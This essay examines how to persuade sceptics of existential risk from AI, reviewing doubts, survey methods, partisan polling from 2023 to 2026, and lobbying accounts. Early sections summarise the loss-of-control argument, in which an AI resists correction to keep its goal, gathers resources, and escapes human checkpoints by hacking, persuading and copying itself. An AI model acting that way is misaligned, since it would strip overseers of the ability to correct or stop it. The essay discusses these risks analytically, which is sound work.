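# Persuading sceptics of existential risk from AI: arguments, security analogies and the evidence that they change minds

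## What sceptics doubt and how a change of mind is measured

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently ends human control over the future. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Other specialists think the worry is baseless. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of catastrophe with the view of Yann LeCun, another Turing laureate, that the chance is effectively zero.

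A sceptic is someone who doubts that the risk is real, large, near or worth government action. People who want governments to act have to know which of these doubts they face. They also have to decide what counts as success, since a listener can come to think extinction is more likely and still oppose every bill on the subject.

### The argument that AI could escape control

Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual argument for how the first could lead to the second. People find it hard to specify what they want a machine to do. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, gathers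 resources and keeps its goal unchanged. A system that can improve itself might quickly surpass human ability. When its makers see that it is pursuing the wrong goal and try to correct it, it has a reason to resist, and a superintelligent system would probably succeed.

Writers define "existential" differently. Swoboda and colleagues restrict the word to extinction. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, also count near-extinction and a world where humans can no longer make meaningful choices, but not one where AI systems merely hold political power. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) adds a slow route to catastrophe, in which smaller harms erode economies and institutions until a shock causes a collapse. The definition matters for surveys because the same people should give higher estimates for "extinction or severe disempowerment" than for extinction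 alone.

### Five doubts

Some sceptics think the danger is impossible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes loss of control as a category that policy circles often associate with science fiction. That association is hardly an argument, but Cappelen and colleagues discuss a related argument that is serious. Intelligence may not be a single quantity. Learning, planning, language and creativity are separate abilities, and progress in each need not add up to one thing of which a machine could have vastly more than a person. One reply is to imagine a mind that has human thoughts a trillion times faster. A better reply, because it avoids the disputed concept, is that millions of human-level systems in charge of economies and weapons could be dangerous enough. Other doubts are empirical. Today's language models may never learn to plan, or may run out of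 human text to train on. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such obstacles matter more over decades than over millennia, but this is little help to a senator deciding how to vote this year. These sceptics have not been given a believable mechanism for the danger, and vivid descriptions of how terrible extinction would be do not provide one.

Others grant that the danger is possible and think it improbable, usually because they expect people to step in. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was simply not to build one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people would not notice and turn the machines off (he has since voiced more worry, mainly about misuse). Swoboda and colleagues turn such remarks into a "checkpoints" argument. Before it could destroy anyone, a superintelligence would need people to build it, supply it with power and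 chips, automate the economy and let it near weapons, and at each point people could refuse. They find the later checkpoints weak, since a superintelligence could hack, persuade, earn money and copy itself. The earliest checkpoint, declining to build the thing, is more promising, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree to stop. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a group campaigning on AI risk, requested in 2023. (One of the co-authors, Risto Uuk, works there.)

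Their case against the later checkpoints assumes a machine that already outclasses humanity at everything relevant. LeCun denies that such a machine would arrive alone or suddenly. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) reconstructs his view as expecting each advance to spread fast through the industry and bring countermeasures with it, such as a personal AI assistant that filters out manipulative messages as a spam filter does. Persuading him would require arguments about how fast AI progresses and how advances spread.

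Cappelen and colleagues break down the claim that catastrophe is improbable. Humanity survives if science stalls, if it bans the research, if powerful systems have harmless goals, or if overseers reliably catch and disable the dangerous ones. Suppose someone gives each safeguard a 70% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed. Catastrophe requires all four to fail, so its probability is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. At 50% each, it is 6.25%. If an argument lowers the first person's estimate for the ban alone from 70% to 40%, the probability of catastrophe doubles to about 1.6%. A good argument on one point can therefore produce a change that barely shows up in a survey.

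Other sceptics object that the danger is too distant. In Field's survey of 111 AI specialists, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% agreed with both. Only about one in ten of the people he approached replied, and he published in February 2025, which is long ago in this field. Doubts about timing can also lead to doubts about the size of the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill over 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median expert gave 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is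 rapid. The relevant evidence for these sceptics is therefore about the pace of progress.

Sceptics can complain that extinction talk distracts from present harms without taking a view on how likely extinction is. Swoboda and colleagues divide this complaint into four alleged effects: extinction talk inflates investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and shifts legislators' attention there too. For each, they ask whether the effect exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would crowd out work on bias, privacy or misinformation. Their best example is Gavin Newsom, governor of California, who in 2024 signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They conclude that the complaint is largely unsupported, though they allow some trade-offs. That seems fair, but a few bills and search trends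 cannot show how much attention present harms would have received without extinction talk. An experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), found no loss of concern about current harms among individuals, but this leaves open whether extinction talk affects funding or official agendas.

According to a related argument, from "human frailty", AI endangers people only through human carelessness, folly or malice, so ordinary measures against those failings are enough. In an analysis since published in the peer-reviewed journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, Swoboda and colleagues answer that the claim is trivial if every accident counts as frailty, and that one may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter. Both arguments concern how to divide money and attention, and a higher estimate of the danger does not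 settle that dispute.

Finally, a person may accept the risk and still think regulation worse, or fear that it would give China the lead. Swoboda and colleagues do not reconstruct this objection, but Newsom raised it when explaining his veto. He said the bill could burden California's companies in a competitive global market and, by targeting the largest models, overlooked smaller ones that might be as dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues state the objection more sharply: a ban works only if the whole world agrees, but each country and company gains by carrying on, which is a game theory problem. Someone who reasons this way might put the risk at 30% and still vote no. More frightening evidence could even strengthen their opposition, because they would not want a rival to be the first to have a technology powerful enough to end human control. The useful answers to this objection concern verification,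 enforcement and the burden of particular rules.

For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 120 AI experts and 400 American voters to rate the likelihood and damage of AI risks separately. Both groups rated existential outcomes as less likely than economic or ethical harms but more damaging. The researchers suggest discussing causes when people disagree about likelihood, and the chain of effects when they disagree about damage. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that disputes over existential risk rest mainly on forecasts and causal claims. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. If voters reason like these guests, appealing to values will do little to persuade someone who thinks the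 danger is impossible or remote. But voters may not reason like them, and people don't always state the reasons that persuade them.

### What studies record

Researchers who test a message usually ask about one or more of five things: the probability a person states, how worried the person feels, how the issue ranks against others (its salience), support for a specific measure, and intention to act, such as by writing to a legislator.

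Which of these a question measures depends on its wording. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard. One question asked for the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. Another asked about agreement with the 2023 statement on a "global priority". Despite that phrase, the second question does not measure salience, because people can agree without ranking AI risk above any other concern. Asking them to rank it against inflation, crime or health care would measure salience.

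A person's risk estimate, worry, support for testing and intention to act can change independently, and even in opposite directions. Someone may raise their estimate but conclude that nothing can be done, which lowers their intention to act. A story about their own family can make someone more worried without changing their forecast. Learning that tests are cheap can increase someone's support for testing but also lower their estimate of the danger because tests now seem likely to work.

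*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of this kind in two experiments on other subjects. Participants used an AI system to help them write a story about their own lives after a policy failure. One experiment concerned cuts to science funding and the other cyberattacks on satellites. Compared with reading an expert-written story, the exercise made the issue feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. (With bell-shaped scores, 0.36 would move an average person above about 64% of the comparison group.) Despite these similar shifts in feeling, policy attitudes rose by only 0.16 for science funding, against 0.54 for satellites. Some of that difference may come from a change in measurement, since the researchers replaced two attitude questions with seven sliders between the experiments.

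A headline result can hide this. In an invented example, a researcher randomly assigns 200 people to see either a message about AI risk or a text about gardening, then asks everyone to estimate the probability of catastrophe and say whether they support mandatory testing of AI systems.

| Answer | Gardening text (100 people) | AI-risk message (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 60 |
| 10% | 30 | 20 |
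| 50% | 0 | 10 |
| 70% | 10 | 10 |
| Mean probability | 10% | 14% |
| Median probability | 0% | 0% |
| Support mandatory testing | 55 | 55 |

The mean estimate rises from 10% to 14%, which a press release could truthfully call a 40% increase in perceived risk, but support for testing does not change. Perhaps the people who changed their estimate already supported testing. Or perhaps the message won five supporters and lost five others, who decided that America must build such a powerful technology before China does. The totals would be the same in both cases, but each case calls for a different next step.

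### Separating persuasion from its imitations

The mean and median differ in the table because a few very high answers pull the mean up, and no answer can fall below zero to offset them. The median is the middle answer, so it doesn't depend on how extreme the others are. The same gap appears in a real survey of 2,778 researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The median answer to the question that Kestin and Soares later adapted was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. A message can raise the mean by making a small minority much more alarmed, without changing the typical listener's view. Answer categories also distort the measured change. Kestin and Soares offered ranges and scored each at its midpoint, so a person who went from 4% to 6% counts as having gone from 2.5% to 12.5%.

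In the invented experiment, chance alone decides who reads which text. This random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in politics, education and prior belief. The people who read about gardening are the control group. Other influences on both groups, such as the day's news, cancel out in the comparison, so the remaining difference estimates the effect of the message, with some error due to chance. Field did something similar with his specialists. Some read a warning about advanced AI, and others read a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither general intelligence nor extinction.

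A before-and-after design asks the same people twice and has no such comparison. About 180 people attended the Harvard event, and 89 answered both surveys. They had chosen to come to a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. A rise in their answers could reflect the arguments or a demand effect, in which respondents give the answer they think is wanted. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and note that anonymous polling reduces it but does not remove it.

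Random assignment alone does not remove demand effects, because people who have just read a warning about AI can guess what the researcher hopes to hear, unlike people who have read about gardening. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore used two control groups. One read a story on the same policy issue, so its members could guess the study's purpose about as easily as participants who wrote their own. The other used the same AI system to write about meeting a celebrity or about sounds turning into colours, which isolates the effect of the writing exercise. For satellites, policy attitudes rose relative to both control groups. For science funding, the rise relative to the unrelated-writing group was 0.10 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance.

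## Polls on who doubts the risk, and the party gap since 2023

In 2023, American conservatives were about as concerned as liberals about AI causing the end of humanity. Liberals have since become more concerned, while conservatives' views have barely changed. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 44% and 61%.

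Almost all of that change happened among liberals. A poll that includes 600 liberals has a margin of error of about four points for that group, and a change between two such polls has a margin of about six. The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to put down to chance, while the one-point fall among conservatives is indistinguishable from no change. Conservatives are now the more sceptical side because liberals became more worried. Even so, a persuader who assumes that a conservative doubts the risk will be wrong about 44% of the time.

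### How large the gap is depends on the question

In another poll from the same month, the two sides look closer. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the answers by 2024 presidential vote.

| Answer | All adults | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
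| Significant risk | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| *Moderate or higher (sum)* | *63%* | *61%* | *72%* |
| Pause development | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue development | 31% | 40% | 28% |
| Don't know whether to pause or continue | 22% | 16% | 13% |

The sum for all adults matches the 63% that Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes from Politico. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) gives 60% and 70% for the two groups of voters, which look like rounded versions of the same figures. The gap is 10 or 11 points, depending on the source, compared with 17 in YouGov's poll, and a clear majority of Trump voters see at least a moderate risk.

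Part of the difference probably comes from who is in each group. YouGov compared liberals with conservatives, which leaves out moderates. In a CBS News poll of 2,059 adults (2026), 31% were moderate, 31% conservative and 27% liberal. Politico's comparison includes moderates who voted in 2024, and they pull both groups towards the middle. Suppose that 61% of liberals, 52% of moderates and 44% of conservatives are worried, that Harris voters are 60% liberal and 40% moderate, and that Trump voters are 80% conservative and 20% moderate. (The figure for moderates and the mix of voters are invented.) Then about 57% of Harris voters and 46% of Trump voters are worried, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to about 12 even though nobody's answer has changed.

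The regrouping does not explain why the figure is 61% for Trump voters in Politico's poll but 44% for conservatives in YouGov's. The wording probably matters, because YouGov asked about concern and Politico asked about the size of a risk. Someone who sees a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity in a century or two could still say they aren't concerned about it.

Politico's answer scale also affects the results. Counting "moderate" as alarmed adds more than a quarter of the sample to that side, and it is a comfortable answer for someone who has never thought about the question. Leaving it out hardly changes the party gap, which is nine points when only the top two answers are counted (43% of Harris voters and 34% of Trump voters). The two groups appear to agree perfectly only on the top answer, which 17% of each chose. Some people who choose the end of a scale are clicking without much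 thought, and they have no obvious reason to lean towards one party.

The format of a question can change people's answers about extinction, even when the question isn't about AI. In an earlier poll, YouGov asked about possible causes one at a time, and 70% of Americans called nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 44% said the same of AI. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people could pick up to three of the most likely causes, and 55% picked nuclear war. The level of alarm in one poll is therefore a poor baseline for another, whether the comparison is between years or between parties.

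The best evidence that conservatives are not especially sceptical of the risk comes from Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a poll of 1,004 registered voters that ended on 2 March 2026. It found that 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans. The share was 58% among Republicans, 61% among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement and 63% among very conservative voters. If Republicans made up about 40% of the sample, the share among everyone else would have been about 48%. Subgroups in a sample of this size have wide margins of error, but all three conservative groups, which overlap, were above the overall figure.

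YouGov, also in early 2026, found the opposite pattern, with 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned that a technology would end the human race. So the Fox News result can't be dismissed as merely old, even though liberals may have grown more worried between March and September. The two polls probably differ because Fox News asked about control, while YouGov asked about extinction, and about technology in general. Being ruled by machines may trouble conservatives in a way that extinction does not, perhaps because it resembles other threats to liberty that they already take seriously, though this is a guess. Existential risk includes the permanent end of human control, so a voter who fears that outcome but not extinction is not a sceptic.

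At the other extreme, a poll of 18–21 September found a gap of 24 points between Democrats and Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said AI's risks are very serious. The question covered AI's risks in general, so someone worried about jobs or electricity bills could give the same answer as someone worried about extinction. The poll is therefore decent evidence that Republicans are less worried about AI, but weaker evidence about their views on extinction.

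As of September 2026, conservatives were more sceptical of the danger than liberals, by roughly 10 to 17 points on questions about humanity's survival. In the Politico poll, 39% of Trump voters and 28% of Harris voters did not see even a moderate risk, though some of them may have had no opinion. Because the two candidates won similar numbers of votes, there are about seven such Harris voters for every ten such Trump voters. A campaign that addresses only conservatives would miss these Harris voters.

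### Doubts about regulation

In the Politico poll, 61% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk and 44% wanted a pause, so at least 17% saw the risk but did not choose a pause. The equivalent figure for Harris voters is at least 14%. Many voters in both groups therefore see the danger without supporting that particular policy, and Trump voters seem only slightly more likely to do so.

Asking about a pause is also a demanding test of policy support, because Politico's question left out slowing down, the option that most people seem to prefer. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, offered four options on pace. It found that 30% of adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise led with the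 finding that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. People who want a slower pace have no natural answer to a choice between pausing and continuing, which may be one reason 22% of Politico's respondents said they didn't know.

Milder measures are far more popular. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9% were opposed. If Republicans are 30% of adults, as they were in the CBS News sample of May 2026, then most Republicans supported the standards, because the 14% of adults who opposed them or had no opinion would make up less than half of Republicans even if all of them were Republican. Quinnipiac also found 73% of adults concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but this doesn't show that most Republicans are concerned, since the other 27% could in principle include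 nearly every Republican.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll of Americans by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Daily Sabah, which ran the AP story, gives a fuller party comparison. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on human control, but Republicans put more weight than Democrats on economic growth and on competing with countries like China. About three-quarters of Democrats said AI is developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

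Those answers are consistent if many Republicans want AI under human control but also fear what happens if America slows down alone, which is the objection Newsom raised in California. Persuaders need to know how many Republicans would give up some of the lead over China for more control, but the AP-NORC question can't show this because it did not make respondents choose between the two aims.

Republican opposition to regulation can also weaken. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials of counties, towns and townships in 2022 and 2023, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT, with about 500 in each wave. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republican officials and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16. The share of all officials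 who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%.

Hatz and colleagues also found that Democratic and Republican local officials gave similar answers on most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were more favourable to a wide range of policies, from hiring audits to wage subsidies. Some of that difference surely has nothing to do with AI, since a Republican who dislikes wage subsidies will probably also dislike them for workers displaced by AI. Local officials may not think like voters or members of Congress, and opinions may have changed since 2023. Still, the results suggest that a Republican's vote on a bill is not a reliable guide to what he believes about the danger.

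According to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI, and Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans. A Democrat who gives that answer in 2026 may distrust the administration that would carry out the regulation rather than object to regulation itself.

In a December 2025 Fox News poll on who should regulate AI, 28% of voters chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. A majority in every group favoured caution, although Republicans and conservatives were more likely than others to favour moving ahead. In three surveys during 2025, the Institute for Family Studies (2026) found opposition in both parties to a federal law that would override the states' AI laws.

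### Belief without priority

Some people believe AI is dangerous and would support a law against the danger, but never think about either when they vote. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Lakshya Jain (2026) of the magazine The Argument reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought humanity would likely go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. In total, 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

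That leaves about 2% of voters who both expect AI to cause extinction and call it a top issue. They are roughly 7% of the 27% who expect extinction, so people in that group were hardly more likely than voters in general to call AI a top issue. Because of rounding, the share could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%, but even 11% is very low for people who expect extinction.

Jain's title says these voters "don't care", which overstates what the figures show. When asked for their two top issues, people who feel the effects of prices or health care every week will choose those over AI, even if they also care about AI. Some respondents may think there is nothing a politician could do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whom the AP interviewed, brought up the film *Terminator* and then said that he had no means of controlling where AI goes. Others may have answered "likely" as a passing opinion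 that doesn't affect the rest of their thinking. A persuader would need a different approach for each of these groups, and repeating that extinction would be bad wouldn't help with any of them.

The issue may have become more salient since June, after a summer and autumn of alarming news, but the polls taken around the November midterms are poor evidence of it. WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026) reports a post-election survey of voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey by Sacred Heart University and GreatBlue Research. More than 75% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats were concerned about misleading political content made with AI, which is weak evidence of how either group views existential risk.

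Hart Research polled 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six states that vote early in presidential primaries, from 26 October to 3 November. According to Segye Ilbo's *美 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해야"*, 88% wanted the next Democratic nominee to promise a comprehensive AI law in the first year in office, and 83% wanted the nominee to refuse AI companies' money. Who Decides, a group that supports AI regulation, hosted the meeting of Democratic strategists where these results were presented. Respondents can want a promise without giving anything up for it, so the 88% doesn't measure how much the issue matters to them. But if Democratic candidates respond to such results by campaigning on AI, voters will start to hear about it as a Democratic cause.

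### Explanations for the widening gap

AI was an unusually nonpartisan subject until recently. During the 2024 presidential campaign, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked voters who would better handle AI regulation, and 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans chose Harris. That 65-point gap was the smallest of any issue in the survey; on immigration, inflation and the economy the gaps were 75 or 76 points. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, a group that runs psychological studies, found no statistically significant relation between political alignment and overall concern about AI.

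The Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since, reaching 52% again in June 2026. While the total stayed flat, the gap between the parties closed. Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats since 2021, but by June 2025 the shares were 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to the Pew text in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026).

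By early 2026 Democrats had become more negative about AI than Republicans. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in February and March that 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans had a negative view of AI. In April, Fox News (2026) reported that 53% of Republicans viewed AI favourably, while 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably. So this shift began months before the loudest warnings from the laboratories, which came in September.

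One possible cause of the party gap is that people take cues from political leaders, adopting the positions of those they trust or rejecting the positions of those they dislike. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage. In September Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, and Trump rejected the idea. Voters who pay little attention to AI could easily pick up their party's position from this disagreement.

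Polls on the pace of AI fit that account. In a survey that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, published on 8 October, about half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats thought it was developing too fast. The gap grew from five points to about 25, mostly because fewer Republicans held this view. However, the polls differed in pollster, wording and sample, which could explain part of the apparent fall among Republicans.

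The results of YouGov's extinction question fit this theory less well. If Trump had talked conservatives out of their fear, the share who were concerned should have dropped, but it only went from 45% to 44%. It may well be that news since 2023 would have raised conservatives' concern, as it did liberals', if Trump's stance had not held it down. Polls can't test this because they don't measure what conservatives would have thought otherwise.

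Fox News's results are even harder to reconcile with the idea that Republicans' fear of AI follows Trump's cues. In March, MAGA supporters, who should be the quickest to follow him, were among the most worried, with 61% fearing that AI would take control of humans. In April, 57% of MAGA Republicans had a favourable view of AI. If both figures describe roughly the same people, at least 18% of them both liked AI and feared it, because the two shares add up to 118%. Evidently, people can follow Trump on whether AI is good for America and still fear that it will take control.

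The cues on the right are also mixed. Tech Brew (2025) describes a growing split among Republicans between populists and Silicon Valley's allies, and notes that 99 senators voted down a moratorium on state AI laws. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, appeared on the same programme as Sanders at a Washington event in September 2026 to call for a tougher response to AI. The local officials turned towards regulation in 2023 under a Democratic president, when party loyalty would, if anything, have pulled Republicans away from it.

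The warnings of 2026 are a second possible explanation. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for AI companies to cooperate on slowing development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Such warnings could produce YouGov's pattern if only liberals believed them. When Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, told respondents that Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of catastrophe, liberals found the argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

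The timing is a problem for this explanation, because YouGov's published comparison has only two points, 2023 and 2026, and most of the shift among liberals may have happened before September. Quinnipiac polled in March and again in late September, and found little change in the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (53% in the later poll). If the September warnings changed opinion much, they did so only on questions about catastrophe. That is possible, since warnings about extinction don't give people a reason to think worse of AI for everyday tasks such as drafting emails.

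In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Such distrust could raise or lower belief in the risk. Some people may think that careless companies will build something they can't control, while others may think that the companies exaggerate the power of their products. Among Politico's respondents, 26% regarded the warnings as a marketing stunt. Distrust can explain the widening gap only if it grew faster among liberals or led more of them to the first conclusion than the second. The Quinnipiac figure can't show whether either happened, because it is a national total for one month.

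A general turn against AI among Democrats seems to explain the party gap better than the warnings alone. In September 2026, AP polling found that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with about four in ten Republicans. The Democratic figure was about half in 2025. Amodei's warnings about losing control of AI don't concern water supplies or electricity prices. If Democrats' worries about data centres and extinction are rising together, some of the extra concern about extinction is probably disapproval of AI as a whole and the people selling it. Persuaders should be careful about relying on this support, because it may disappear if AI becomes useful or fashionable again, even if nobody changes their mind about whether humans can control a superintelligence.

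Even the best of these explanations is inferred from surveys that usually question different people each time, so the makeup of each group can change. Suppose 42 of 100 liberals were worried about AI ending humanity in 2023, and by 2026 20 of the unworried ones had begun to call themselves moderates. Then 42 of the remaining 80 liberals would be worried, or 52.5%. That would produce more than half of the 19-point rise without anyone changing their opinion of AI. There is no sign that so large a shift happened, but smaller ones would also affect the figures.

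The party gap in any one poll is also partly a gap between the sexes, because women are more likely than men to favour slower AI development and make up a larger share of Democrats than of Republicans. In AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters conducted for an advocacy group, women made up 64% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans. This difference cannot explain why the party gap grew unless the mix of men and women in the parties also changed.

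Interviewing the same people repeatedly solves the problem of groups whose membership changes between polls. Annenberg interviewed most of its panel in both February–March and June–July 2026. Such a survey can identify which people changed their views, but not why. Between interviews, a Republican may have heard Trump dismiss a slowdown, read about rogue AI agents, started using a chatbot at work and seen a data centre built near his house. Isolating the effect of Trump's stance would take a randomised experiment.

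## Accounts from people who argued the case to conservatives and lawmakers

In May and June 2023 a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, writing as Orpheus, had 50 to 70 meetings about AI with congressional staffers. Orpheus had expected many of them to find extinction far-fetched, but according to *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (Orpheus and hath), few did. Some already worried about something like Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. Hardly anyone planned to act, though, and staffers were mostly glad that someone else was thinking about the problem. About one office in ten was considering legislation, and Orpheus counted roughly four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and could help a bill along.

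Staffers don't tell visitors that a meeting was a waste of time, so anyone who briefs legislators also has to allow for politeness. Orpheus gave more weight to actions that took some effort, such as introducing a colleague or sharing a draft. Only a minority of staffers did any of this.

### AE Studio's promise to Republicans

AE Studio, a technology company that also researches alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), spent part of 2024 pitching Republican lawmakers in case Donald Trump won the election. Its staff met representatives of the House task force on AI, senior congressional staffers and think-tank researchers. The company described these conversations that November in *Making a conservative case for alignment*.

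AE Studio's staff began by explaining that developers don't understand what happens inside an AI model, and that models improve fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power. Listeners responded with what the company calls "oh shit, this seems like a big deal" moments. Examples of poor security at the leading laboratories, and of Chinese theft of American technology, made the matter feel urgent. The company found that people needed time to absorb all this before they would act, but that they then began to propose measures themselves, such as more money for the government's AI Safety Institute.

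The company argued that preventing AI from overthrowing humanity is conservative in the most basic sense, since it preserves what earlier generations built. It said an American system that nobody could control would endanger the country's sovereignty as much as a Chinese one, so solving alignment was part of winning the race with China and did not require slowing down. The company asked for a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project and found lawmakers receptive. It advised others to send real conservatives to make the case, "not just people who are kinda pretending to be".

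The account doesn't give the number of meetings or identify any lawmaker who changed position or any bill that resulted. AE Studio's staff also made all their arguments together, so nobody can tell whether listeners responded to the explanation of the technology, to China or to the speakers' politics. A Republican could support a vast research programme because he likes American technology and dislikes Beijing, without thinking extinction any more likely. The company also had an interest in the outcome, since it does the kind of unconventional research it recommended. It discloses this and says it hesitated to lobby for such research until advised to be more direct.

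In 2024 AE Studio thought Trump was probably sympathetic to the basic concern about AI risk, because he had called "super duper AI" frightening. But by September 2026, according to Common Dreams, he was dismissing warnings about AI as "a hoax".

The promise that nobody need slow down drew the most detailed criticism from readers. AE Studio hopes for a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the methods that make AI safe would also make it more useful. One reader objected that this is impossible by definition. The alignment tax is the cost of the cheapest aligned system at a given level of ability, minus the cost of the cheapest system of any kind at that level. Systems of any kind include aligned ones, so if the cheapest system overall costs $1 billion, the cheapest aligned one costs at least that much, and the tax can't fall below zero. This is correct, but AE Studio could accept it and still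 make its argument by saying it hopes the cheapest system will turn out to be an aligned one, which would bring the tax to zero.

The same reader's other, more damaging objection is that safety research may not always make AI more useful. Today, research that teaches a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, because the model would otherwise be unable to do what people want. A superintelligence would easily work out what people want, but it would be difficult to make sure it did it. The fact that safety research makes models more useful now is therefore poor evidence that it will later. If safety does come at the expense of usefulness, lawmakers who supported alignment because it required no such sacrifice will have been given no reason to accept one.

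Another reader worried that AE Studio's pitch could increase the danger if it succeeded. Congress might fund a national project for the sake of safety, and a hawkish director might then use the money to build more powerful systems.

### Miller's appeal to national conservatives

Ten months later, in September 2025, Geoffrey Miller asked a different group of conservatives to stop the race altogether. Miller, a psychology professor who describes himself as a conservative, was speaking at the National Conservatism conference in Washington. About 1,200 people had registered, including many who worked in the administration. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025) gives the full text.

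He started with extinction but soon moved on, telling the audience that when he raises it, "many people seem weirdly unconcerned" because they find it too speculative or too distant. So he asked the audience to suppose that humanity survives and the AI industry gets everything it wants. In that future, he said, children would learn from AI tutors whose values came from San Francisco. Machines would take every job, including any new ones, because they could learn the work faster than people, and families would live on welfare for ever. Young people who grew up with perfect artificial partners would no longer want to marry humans. AI developers, whom he described as mostly atheists, would have built themselves a false god.

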